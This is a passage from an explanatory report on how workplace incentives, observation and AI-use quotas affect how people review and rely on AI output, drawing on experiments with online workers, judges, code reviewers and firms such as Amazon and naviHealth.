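The people in these experiments had much less to lose than employees do. A student who performs badly might have an awkward conversation with a researcher, and an online worker might miss a bonus of 75 pence. A supervisor who can withhold a promotion or dismiss someone should have a stronger effect, though the direction of that effect depends on what the supervisor measures. The pilots' results are a reason not to assume that employees would simply show a larger version of the students' response, because people who already feel responsible may not respond to another demand.

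Experience also seems to change how much people rely on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's estimates. Results from students may therefore exaggerate how readily experienced workers defer and understate how often they reject good advice, as experienced recruiters seem to have done with Dell'Acqua's almost perfect AI.

Online workers resemble some employees more closely than students do. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had typically completed more than 500 earlier tasks on the same platform, for fees that reward speed. Their indifference to a small accuracy bonus is fairly direct evidence about people who review AI output at a fixed price per item. It is weaker evidence about a salaried examiner who handles the same kinds of claims for years and can learn the rules.

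The biggest obstacle to applying the results is that the AI was wrong so often, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and on four in seven of the values that Beck and colleagues scored. At those rates, checking often finds an error, and workers can score better by distrusting the AI even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Beck and colleagues found that people with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate, but a worker who rejected all seven values would have scored 57% and one who accepted them all only 43%. With an AI that is right 99.5% of the time, accepting everything would score 99.5%, and the sceptics' extra corrections would mostly be mistakes.

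For the same reason, pay or accountability that works when errors are common may do little when they are rare. The effect of answering for speed should hold up better when errors are rare, because checking doesn't get faster as the AI improves. An insurer could test both by randomly assigning examiners to supervisors who ask about speed or about accuracy, and seeding a few errors among the drafts for several months.

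## Do workers follow the AI more when the employer is watching?

The insurer's software could also count how often each examiner changes the AI's drafts, and a supervisor could look at that count when deciding whom to promote. An examiner who knew this might approve more drafts to seem comfortable with the new system, or fewer to seem capable without it. In the most direct field experiment on this question, workers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell.

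### The Upwork experiment

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American workers through the freelancing site Upwork to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, knife and truck. For each photograph, the worker chose a category and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told all the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

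The job paid $10. Almog also promised to invite 30% of the workers back to repeat it for $20, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. He randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions, which differed in what the specialist would know:

- Private: the specialist would see only the share of the worker's final answers that were correct.
- Public: the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.
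- Public with information: the specialist would see the same two figures, and Almog told workers that he had assured the specialist of every candidate's good record on Upwork.

In all three conditions, workers knew that the specialist was told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. They therefore had no stated reason to avoid following the AI. The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them.

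| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. They then switched 4.3 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, or about 63 fewer correct answers for every 100 fewer switches.

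The visible group could have lost less by rejecting mainly the AI's bad recommendations, but Almog found no sign that its members had become more selective. He simulated the private group ignoring a random 14% of the recommendations it had followed. In the simulation, that group's improvement over its first answers fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3.

Workers clearly relied on the AI too little, and much of this under-reliance was present without an observer. Following every recommendation would have produced about 85% accuracy, six points more than the private group achieved. Visibility widened that gap and cut the share of workers who beat the AI's accuracy from 24.7% to 18.5%. If the AI had usually been wrong when it disagreed with workers, the same reluctance to switch would have raised their accuracy.

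This is difficult to apply to the insurance examiner. The specialist saw how often workers abandoned their first answers, and a high rate suggests that many of those answers were poor, so some workers may have been hiding their own mistakes as much as their use of the AI. The examiner gives no first answer, and their acceptance rate also includes the drafts they would have agreed with anyway.

### What the workers feared

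The reassurance about workers' records did not weaken the effect of visibility. Visibility reduced switching by 4.6 points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it. Almog had expected a smaller effect with the reassurance, because a specialist who already thinks well of a worker should read less into that worker's AI use. Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. A supervisor's good opinion may therefore not put an examiner at ease, although reading one sentence in a job's instructions is very different from working together for years.

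Almog wanted to find out what workers thought their AI use would reveal about them. He told them that his company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles, and that they could choose to be praised for their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. He also told workers in the public groups that the feedback would include whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

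In the private group, 11.9% of workers chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% in the public groups. Effort was the most popular choice in both, at 57.3% and 48.7%. The instructions may have encouraged the shift, because Almog reminded the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that the compliment could help. But workers gave similar answers in a questionnaire with no compliment at stake, where they rated confidence in their judgment as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, and the most important in work done with AI.

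Almog then tested whether workers would themselves penalise AI use. He asked 93 of the workers he had rehired to score 20 others based on each person's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job. The evaluators had a financial reason to care only about accuracy. The higher they scored someone, the more likely that person was to become their partner, and they earned $0.25 for each answer their partner got right.

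An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point on a 100-point scale, while an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Adopting three more of the AI's recommendations therefore lowered the score slightly more than giving one wrong answer did.

Part of this penalty could be reasonable. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right alone, and an evaluator might take that as a sign of skill. The setup may also have exaggerated the penalty. All 93 evaluators came from the public groups, so they already knew that an employer had thought AI use worth reporting, and they had only two figures to judge each worker by.

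### Embarrassment without money at stake

The Upwork workers may have avoided the AI only because they wanted the better-paid job. Almog (2025) removed that motive in an earlier experiment with 220 online participants, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. Participants did the same kind of task for $7, plus $5 if one randomly chosen final answer was correct. Their pay did not depend on how they used the AI.

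All participants had to join a short video call with Almog afterwards to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that he would also review their AI use and compare it with the average. This group switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% in the other group, and was less accurate (78.2% versus 80.9%). Before the call, 42 of the 110 people in this group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the other.

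The prospect of a minute or two of mild embarrassment thus had about the same effect as that of a better-paid job. In the earlier experiment, the effect appeared only among ethnic minority participants. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and showed no such difference, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. The overall effects were very similar, but both experiments used the same kind of task and the same AI accuracy, and neither shows what happens when the reviewer is an expert or errors are rare.

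### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Workers have reason to worry about how their AI use looks to others. In four experiments with 4,439 people, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them this way. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people judged AI users more harshly than those who got help from a colleague or from other software. The researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes a hiring task in which evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

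The penalty also appears when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers assess the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

These experiments compare using AI with not using it, but an examiner whose employer requires the AI can choose only how often to agree with it. The findings make it plausible that a supervisor would see frequent agreement with the AI as laziness, but the experiments didn't test this.

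The stigma might fade as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI tools are standard, knowing who uses them tells colleagues less about a person. So far, the stigma seems to persist despite near-universal use. In a survey reported in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of American knowledge workers said they used AI at work. In the company's experiment, participants were still 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even though the output was the same. Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in the subject, but its result agrees with the academic experiments.

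### Judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied American judges who decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial and who received a recommendation from a risk-assessment algorithm in each case. Public scrutiny just before a competitive election made judges who were up for re-election much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

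The data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, but the judges released about two-thirds of those defendants, so they had plenty of room to follow its recommendations more often.

It is less clear that the judges were deferring to the algorithm. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble. An approaching election therefore gives judges a reason to detain more people, whatever the algorithm recommends. If judges had become more deferential, they should also have followed more of its recommendations to release. Almog also notes that scrutiny and career incentives rise together before an election, so the study cannot isolate the effect of being watched.

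When judges followed the algorithm more often, Angelova and colleagues found little change in how often defendants missed court or were rearrested before trial. They conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

### When software does the monitoring

Call centre supervisors used to listen to a sample of each worker's calls, but many employers now record every call and analyse it with software. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. Of those in telecommunications and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that estimates the emotional tone of a conversation (sentiment analysis).

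The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that the resulting scores could move the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Some workers reported drops in their scores that nobody could explain, and representatives suspected that the software penalised certain accents. These beliefs are enough to cause stress, but they don't establish how the software calculates its scores.

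In some of these call centres, workers can ask a manager to review a bad score, and workers felt less negative about the software where this was easy. A manager who reviews a score is reviewing AI output, and has the same reasons to defer to it as the insurance examiner. Many managers also understood little about how the software worked, which would make it harder for them to justify overruling a score.

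*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests how far such managers might defer. In the experiment, 382 players of the video game Minecraft repeatedly tried to make an iron pickaxe while a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined their pay. Human managers working alone gave the top rating 46% of the time, while a rule-based AI gave it 1% of the time. Human managers who saw that AI's recommendations gave it 31% of the time, about a third of the way from the human rate to the AI's rate. The researchers did not establish whose ratings were right, so this shift could be over-reliance or a sensible correction.

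### Working for an AI grader

Cost is a strong reason to let an AI grade people's work. In an experiment by Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), ChatGPT graded all the output for $11.67, while three graduate students were paid $6,480 to grade it. The experiment, reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested how AI grading changes the work itself. The researchers hired 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs and offered $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. About half the workers expected ChatGPT to do the ranking, and the rest expected a graduate student. ChatGPT and the students both graded every caption, whichever one the worker expected.

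| Average per caption | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds spent | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's score, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' score, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The researchers concluded that quality had fallen because, among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader gave lower scores to those written for ChatGPT. But this conclusion depends on treating length as separate from quality. Longer captions tend to contain more detail, and both kinds of grader preferred them. Without the adjustment for length, the human graders slightly favoured the captions written for ChatGPT.

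The doubling of pasted text is more relevant to reliance. Pasted text can come from anywhere, so it is an imperfect sign of AI use, but the increase suggests that people used outside help more freely when they didn't expect a person to judge the result. In the two image experiments, people used the AI less when a person would see how much they relied on it. An insurer that replaced its supervisors with an AI grader might therefore remove some of the embarrassment that discourages examiners from following the AI. This is still a guess, because nobody in the caption experiment had to decide whether an AI's answer was right.

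AI grading can also reduce effort, which matters because checking AI output takes effort. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Among the half who cared less about the cause, those who expected an AI to assess their message spent 36 to 40 seconds (12–14%) less on it than those who expected people to. Neither paying for better messages nor telling volunteers that the AI would look for human qualities such as sympathy closed the gap. Volunteers who cared more about the cause worked equally hard for either grader.

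Volunteers doubted that the AI could recognise a good message, and this doubt accounted for about a quarter of the drop in time they spent writing. An examiner who thought an AI grader couldn't tell a careful decision from a careless one would likewise have less reason to be careful. The drop in quality was less certain than the drop in time, since spending longer on the messages improved them only slightly.

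The Minecraft experiment suggests that AI evaluation doesn't always discourage people. The rule-based AI paid players 40% less than human managers did, yet Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation. A second AI that cut pay by 60% did lower motivation. Players seemed to take a disappointing rating less personally when it came from the rule-based AI. The experiment was also a mild test of how people respond to low pay, because players spent about 40 minutes on a familiar game.

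People may also change their work to suit what they think the grader wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025) reports that job candidates presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed it valued analysis. Similarly, an examiner might approve more of the AI's drafts if they believed an AI grader preferred this, even if it did not.

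### When visibility should increase deference

Almog's model of the Upwork task predicts when being watched would make people follow the AI more. With no observer, a worker should switch whenever their confidence in their first answer is below κ, the AI's chance of being right. When an evaluator can see the switches, the threshold becomes

κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for a switch, measured in correct answers. With κ at 0.85 and a penalty of 0.36, a worker would switch only when less than 49% sure of the first answer. If the evaluator instead rewarded each switch as much as a tenth of a correct answer, λ would be −0.10, and the worker would switch even when 94% sure. Accuracy falls in both cases, because the worker sometimes gives up the answer more likely to be right.

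The same reasoning applies to an examiner who has read the receipt and is 70% sure that the AI's refusal is wrong. Overriding it raises the chance of a correct decision from 30% to 70%. If a correct decision is worth $10 to the examiner, the override is worth $4. An examiner who expects to lose more than $4 worth of bonus or a supervisor's goodwill by disagreeing will approve a refusal they believe is wrong, which would be knowing deference, the strong form of automation bias.

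An employer could reward workers for agreeing with the AI by setting an adherence target, which scores them on that agreement, or by questioning only those who override it. A worker who expects legal blame for overriding the AI would have a similar reason to agree with it.

The Upwork experiment did not test any of these conditions, because its evaluator was told to reward only accuracy. Almog could test them by repeating the experiment with an evaluator who openly favours workers who embrace AI. He would also need to count how often workers abandon a right answer for a wrong one, since workers who switch more may be correcting their mistakes.

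There is better evidence that employers can get people to use AI. Using surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that employers' investments in chatbots raised adoption. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm whose workers organised their AI use around a required minimum, partly by gaming it. Neither result shows that workers accepted more wrong answers, because people can use a chatbot more often and still check everything it produces.

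An experiment on workplace norms comes somewhat closer to answering this question. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine being a new consultant who sees whether others in the firm usually consult an AI tool or a senior analyst, then gets help with a report from one of them. The client then complains about the report. People reported more regret when the consultant had chosen the AI, but the difference was smaller when using AI was the norm. Whether a superior or colleagues had set that norm made no significant difference.

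If people expect to regret a mistake less when everyone around them uses the AI, they may be more willing to accept its advice. But the participants were describing how they felt about a decision already made for them in the story. The alternative to the AI was also a more experienced colleague, whereas an examiner who overrides a draft usually has only their own reading of the file to rely on.

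## What happens to review when firms reward AI use and output?

An employer can discourage checking without rewarding agreement with the AI. A bonus for every closed claim would discourage it much as the insurer's quota does, because examiners would earn less if they spent more time reading each file. If the insurer instead scored examiners on how often they used the AI, they could raise their scores without making better decisions.

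Software companies have the most detailed records of what happens under such rewards, because their systems log each step of a review. A programmer submits each change to a product's code as a "pull request", and a colleague comments on it, asks for revisions or approves it. The programmer can then merge the change into the product. Because programmers now write much of their code with AI, the colleague is often reviewing AI output submitted under the programmer's name.

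### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by the number of merged changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

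The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

The number of active developers also grew, so total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. The first two columns below show how the share of changes that got each kind of review shifted. The last two combine those shares with the growth in volume to estimate roughly how many changes got each kind of review for every 100 the company used to handle.

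| | Share before | Share by the end | Number before | Number by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell by almost half. But people commented on about two-thirds more changes in total than before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals (those without any written comment) roughly doubled. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

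Software filled much of the gap. AI reviewers examined about 19% of changes at the start of the period and 84% by the end. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

A target for merged changes gives reviewers little reason to look for faults, because an approval adds to the count immediately and a fault found in review delays it. Most reviewers also write code, so reviewing a colleague's change takes time away from their own. In Skitka's 2000 experiment, students who had to answer for their speed checked the aid less, and these reviewers are in a similar position.

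### Did the software get worse?

The company's records don't show a drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one and can be a sign of trouble, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes by the end. For a typical developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimated that reverts had risen 1.4-fold while changes of all kinds had risen 1.8-fold.

The researchers also checked whether people who submitted AI-written changes went on to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code within a week or two. If the changes were introducing more faults, such fixes should have been unusually common, but people were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature.

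These are fairly weak tests. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and a company that looks at its code less may notice fewer problems. The search for repairs covered only fixes by the same author and couldn't link a fix to the lines it repaired. Neither measure captures service failures or code that works now but will be hard to change in two years.

Bug fixes per developer, however, rose about 2.6 times, much faster than changes overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, which would be good news, or they may have been fixing new ones. The data couldn't settle this because He and colleagues had no access to records from the company's fault-tracking system.

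It is also unclear how much protection the company lost. An approval without comments may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out the small mistakes, a person may have less to add. But a reviewer may also be reassured too easily when the AI flags nothing, as some of the mammogram readers seem to have been. If the queueing model is right that a busier team should let riskier work through unread, some of the reduction in review may have been a sensible use of limited time.

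Reviewers showed little sign of trusting AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Review therefore seems to have thinned for all code, which fits a shortage of time better than deference to AI. However, the company applied the "AI-written" label itself and may have used it more for certain kinds of change.

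The evidence shows that people examined a smaller share of the code. It doesn't establish whether AI made the code worse or whether review mattered, because the available measures could detect only a large and sudden loss of quality. Deliberately planting errors before and after the target took effect would have shown whether reviewers were missing more.

### Why the target's own effect is unknown

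The study can't separate the target's role in the thinner review from that of everything else that changed. Every engineer received the email at the same time, so there was no comparison group without a target. Claude Code, a new AI coding tool, arrived at about the same time. Three stronger models followed in September, November and February, and AI reviewers spread through the company over the same months.

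He and colleagues could partly solve this problem for output because developers started using AI at different times. They compared each developer's output before and after, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for general trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The shift at the date of the mandate itself was only about 10% in their basic model, and nearly zero when they used a broader definition of who had adopted AI.

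Still, many developers started using AI in the months after the email, and some may have done so because of it. If so, the comparison would attribute to the tools an effect that began with the target.

The researchers could not make even this partial comparison for review, because the AI reviewers reached all developers at once, including those who didn't use AI. They could only describe the trend, which has several possible explanations. Engineers may have approved changes without reading them carefully because they felt pressure to meet the target. Better tools may have produced more code than people could read, which could have happened without a target. Managers may also have decided that software could do much of the reviewing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to study a similar company with the same tools and no target, or one that introduced its target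 team by team.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on how much its developers could spend on the tools. Its technology chief set one goal for the whole organisation. An engineer whose own bonus depended on merged changes might have cut more corners in review, or had more reason to split their work into more changes.

### Trends in open-source projects

Some of the same changes have appeared in open-source projects, which publish their code and often accept outside contributions. No single employer sets an output target across them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth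 of reviews.

In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for AI agents' code rose, so general leniency alone doesn't explain the rise. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had grown used to AI-written code and were inspecting it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

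But reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want fixed. If the code had improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers read as closely as ever. Yu and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, because the makers of the AI agents updated them during the study and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality.

Another analysis of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that human review of changes by AI agents became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the share for code written by people, which stayed at about 14%.

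The developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who looked at 40.1% of the agents' changes, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The insurer would also have to decide whether examiners count as independent reviewers if it let them generate a draft with the AI and then approve it themselves. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that human review must shrink wherever AI writes the code.

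### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether they felt rushed, which logs of approvals can't show. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the study took place at an unnamed large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy reviewing loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

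Developers who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now. The remaining respondents in each row said that nothing had changed.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| Received changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
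| Found that the author couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |

Only about 240 to 320 people answered each of these questions, because the researchers split the survey to keep it short. About 9% of those invited took part, and developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. But the answers were mixed. Respondents said code authors ignored their comments less often than before, for example, and there was no clear change in how often colleagues merged code respondents had wanted to review.

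In interviews, the reasons developers gave for the pressure included long queues, not wanting to hold up colleagues, and authors who "want an approval, they don't want a review". Some also blamed management. One said that numbers such as the need "to merge 3 PRs a week" may carry more weight in performance reviews. Another complained that leaders expected AI to speed everything up and made no allowance for review time.

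This is the study's most direct link between appraisals and hurried review, and it comes from a few people's accounts. Many developers in the survey felt pressure to go faster, but the survey doesn't show how much of that pressure came from how their employer judged them.

In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that using AI had improved the quality of their own reviews, while 4% said it had reduced it. For speed, 68% said it had helped and 11% said it had slowed them down. Many used it to understand an unfamiliar change or to decide where to look, which could help them find errors rather than replace their own checking.

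These answers can be consistent with the complaints about thoroughness. A reviewer may do a better job on a given change with AI than without it, yet be less thorough than two years ago because there are more changes and each is larger. The questions also went mostly to different people. Neither set of answers measures accuracy, and reviewers can be wrong about how well they are doing. Even among those who used AI to review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on it.

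AI did not clearly relieve the backlog either. Developers who used it for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think this is most likely because people with long queues turn to AI for help.

### A quota for questions

Unlike the software company, which rewarded output, a large Chinese medical-device company set a quota for AI use. In March 2025, it gave its office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they fell short again.

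The requirement got people to try the tool, and 59.1% had used it at least once by the end of June. But *When Less Is More*, which analyses the text of every query, shows that many were aiming for the required number. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. About 31% of queries were exact repeats of the employee's earlier ones or unrelated to work.

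That figure may understate the gaming, because someone could avoid being counted by rewording a pointless question. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but repeats clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the target fell, which suggests that most were not.

In July, after complaints that meeting the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 told their staff straight away, 8 did so later in the year and 15 kept enforcing the old target until at least December. This unplanned difference let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

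| Effect of the lower target, per employee | Change |
|---|---|
| All queries per month | −28.7 (about 30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Monthly sales, sales staff only | +7% |

The company therefore had little reason to want about 90% of the lost queries. The sales result is more surprising, but it comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Although it held up when the researchers left out any one branch, eight is a small number to generalise from.

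Time saved on queries probably can't explain all of it. Even at five minutes each, 29 queries would take less than two and a half hours, or about 1.5% of a 160-hour working month. The researchers suggest that the rush to meet the quota may also have crowded out sales work at the end of the month, or that salespeople may have used the assistant for better purposes once they had fewer queries to fill. They couldn't separate these explanations. The branches also chose when to switch, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

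The researchers saw what employees asked but not what they did with the answers, so the study measures how people game a quota but not whether they accept wrong output. Someone who asks one sensible question and copies a wrong answer into a customer's contract would appear to be using AI well.

The same ambiguity would arise if the insurer set a quota for AI use, because a count of queries wouldn't show what the queries were for. An examiner could meet the quota by asking the AI to find evidence against its own draft, which might catch more errors, or by requesting summaries that nobody reads.

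### AI use in performance reviews

Employers have begun to judge people partly by how much they use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. A common measure is the number of tokens used, which are the small units of text that a language model processes. This number is easy to collect, but workers can easily inflate it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

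The best-documented example is Amazon, which set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* reported that some staff were automating unnecessary tasks so managers would see them using AI more. A leaderboard called KiroRank also scored employees on their activity on the company's AI coding platform. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported that some employees had AI agents do pointless tasks to climb the rankings, at Amazon's expense. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been an official tool.

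The company did not give up on the measures themselves. In a memo to its software engineers in October 2026, its engineering leaders called token counts and similar figures "deeply flawed", but said that the figures had tracked the results that matter and were appropriate to use with care when engineers think about their careers. The leaders did not say in the memo whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions, but an engineer reading it could reasonably suspect that they do.

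A correlation between AI use and good results is also weaker support than it sounds. Productive engineers may use more AI because they have more work under way. If so, pushing others to use more tokens would not make them equally productive. The correlation may also weaken once people know that their measured AI use affects their careers, as KiroRank illustrated.

Measures that seem more sensible may be more worrying for reviewers. The memo says that Amazon has also relied on counts of code changes and reviews, and a plain count of reviews gives a silent approval the same credit as an hour of careful reading. However, the memo also tells engineers that if AI does not help with their work, they should document the reasons and raise them with their manager, and that doing so shows good judgment. That could protect someone who rejects the AI for good reason, if their manager agrees.

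An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says that the leaderboard ranked the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 staff and closed two days after it became public. The article also says that Meta's head of human resources had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 appraisals. Twenty-six employees have since sued, alleging that the company considered token use and AI activity when it chose whom to lay off, and that the count kept running while people were on sick or parental leave. Employees who believe these allegations have a strong reason to keep their AI use high.

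Cost may make firms less eager to reward AI use. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that employers were changing their incentives as the bills came in. But a company that stops rewarding token use to save money doesn't necessarily start rewarding workers for checking AI output.

Usage figures are appealing partly because the work itself is difficult to judge. Managers in Singapore struggle to tell whose thinking is behind the work they appraise and how much of it AI did, according to a survey in AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). The survey was commissioned by monday.com, which sells software for managing work. Asking employees may not help much either. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes workers who feel pushed to use AI even when it slows them down and who exaggerate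 how much it has helped.

By contrast, the cybersecurity company Mimecast gives employees no credit for the time AI saves them, though its managers consider AI in performance reviews. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), Tim Seamans, who leads the company's AI efforts, says Mimecast rewards the value people create and how they rethink their work. It ties bonuses partly to company-wide results.

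Refusing to reward saved time removes one incentive to skip checks. If the insurer paid examiners for the minutes the AI saved them, those who approved every draft unread would get the largest payment. But Mimecast's employees still have reason to watch their AI usage. AI agents regularly send managers reports on how much AI each person uses and how efficiently, and Seamans says that people who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. An employee might create a great deal of value by spending an afternoon finding a serious mistake in the AI's work, but a usage report wouldn't show that value.

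## What happens when agreement with the algorithm is the target?

An adherence target rewards workers for agreeing with the AI's output, while a quota for AI use leaves them free to disagree with it. In 2023 naviHealth, a company that manages older Americans' rehabilitation for health insurers, set an adherence target for the staff who review patients' stays in nursing homes. The resulting dispute is still in court.

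### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public insurance for people who are over 65 or have disabilities. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described its algorithm, nH Predict, in four 2023 stories collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay and suggest a discharge date.

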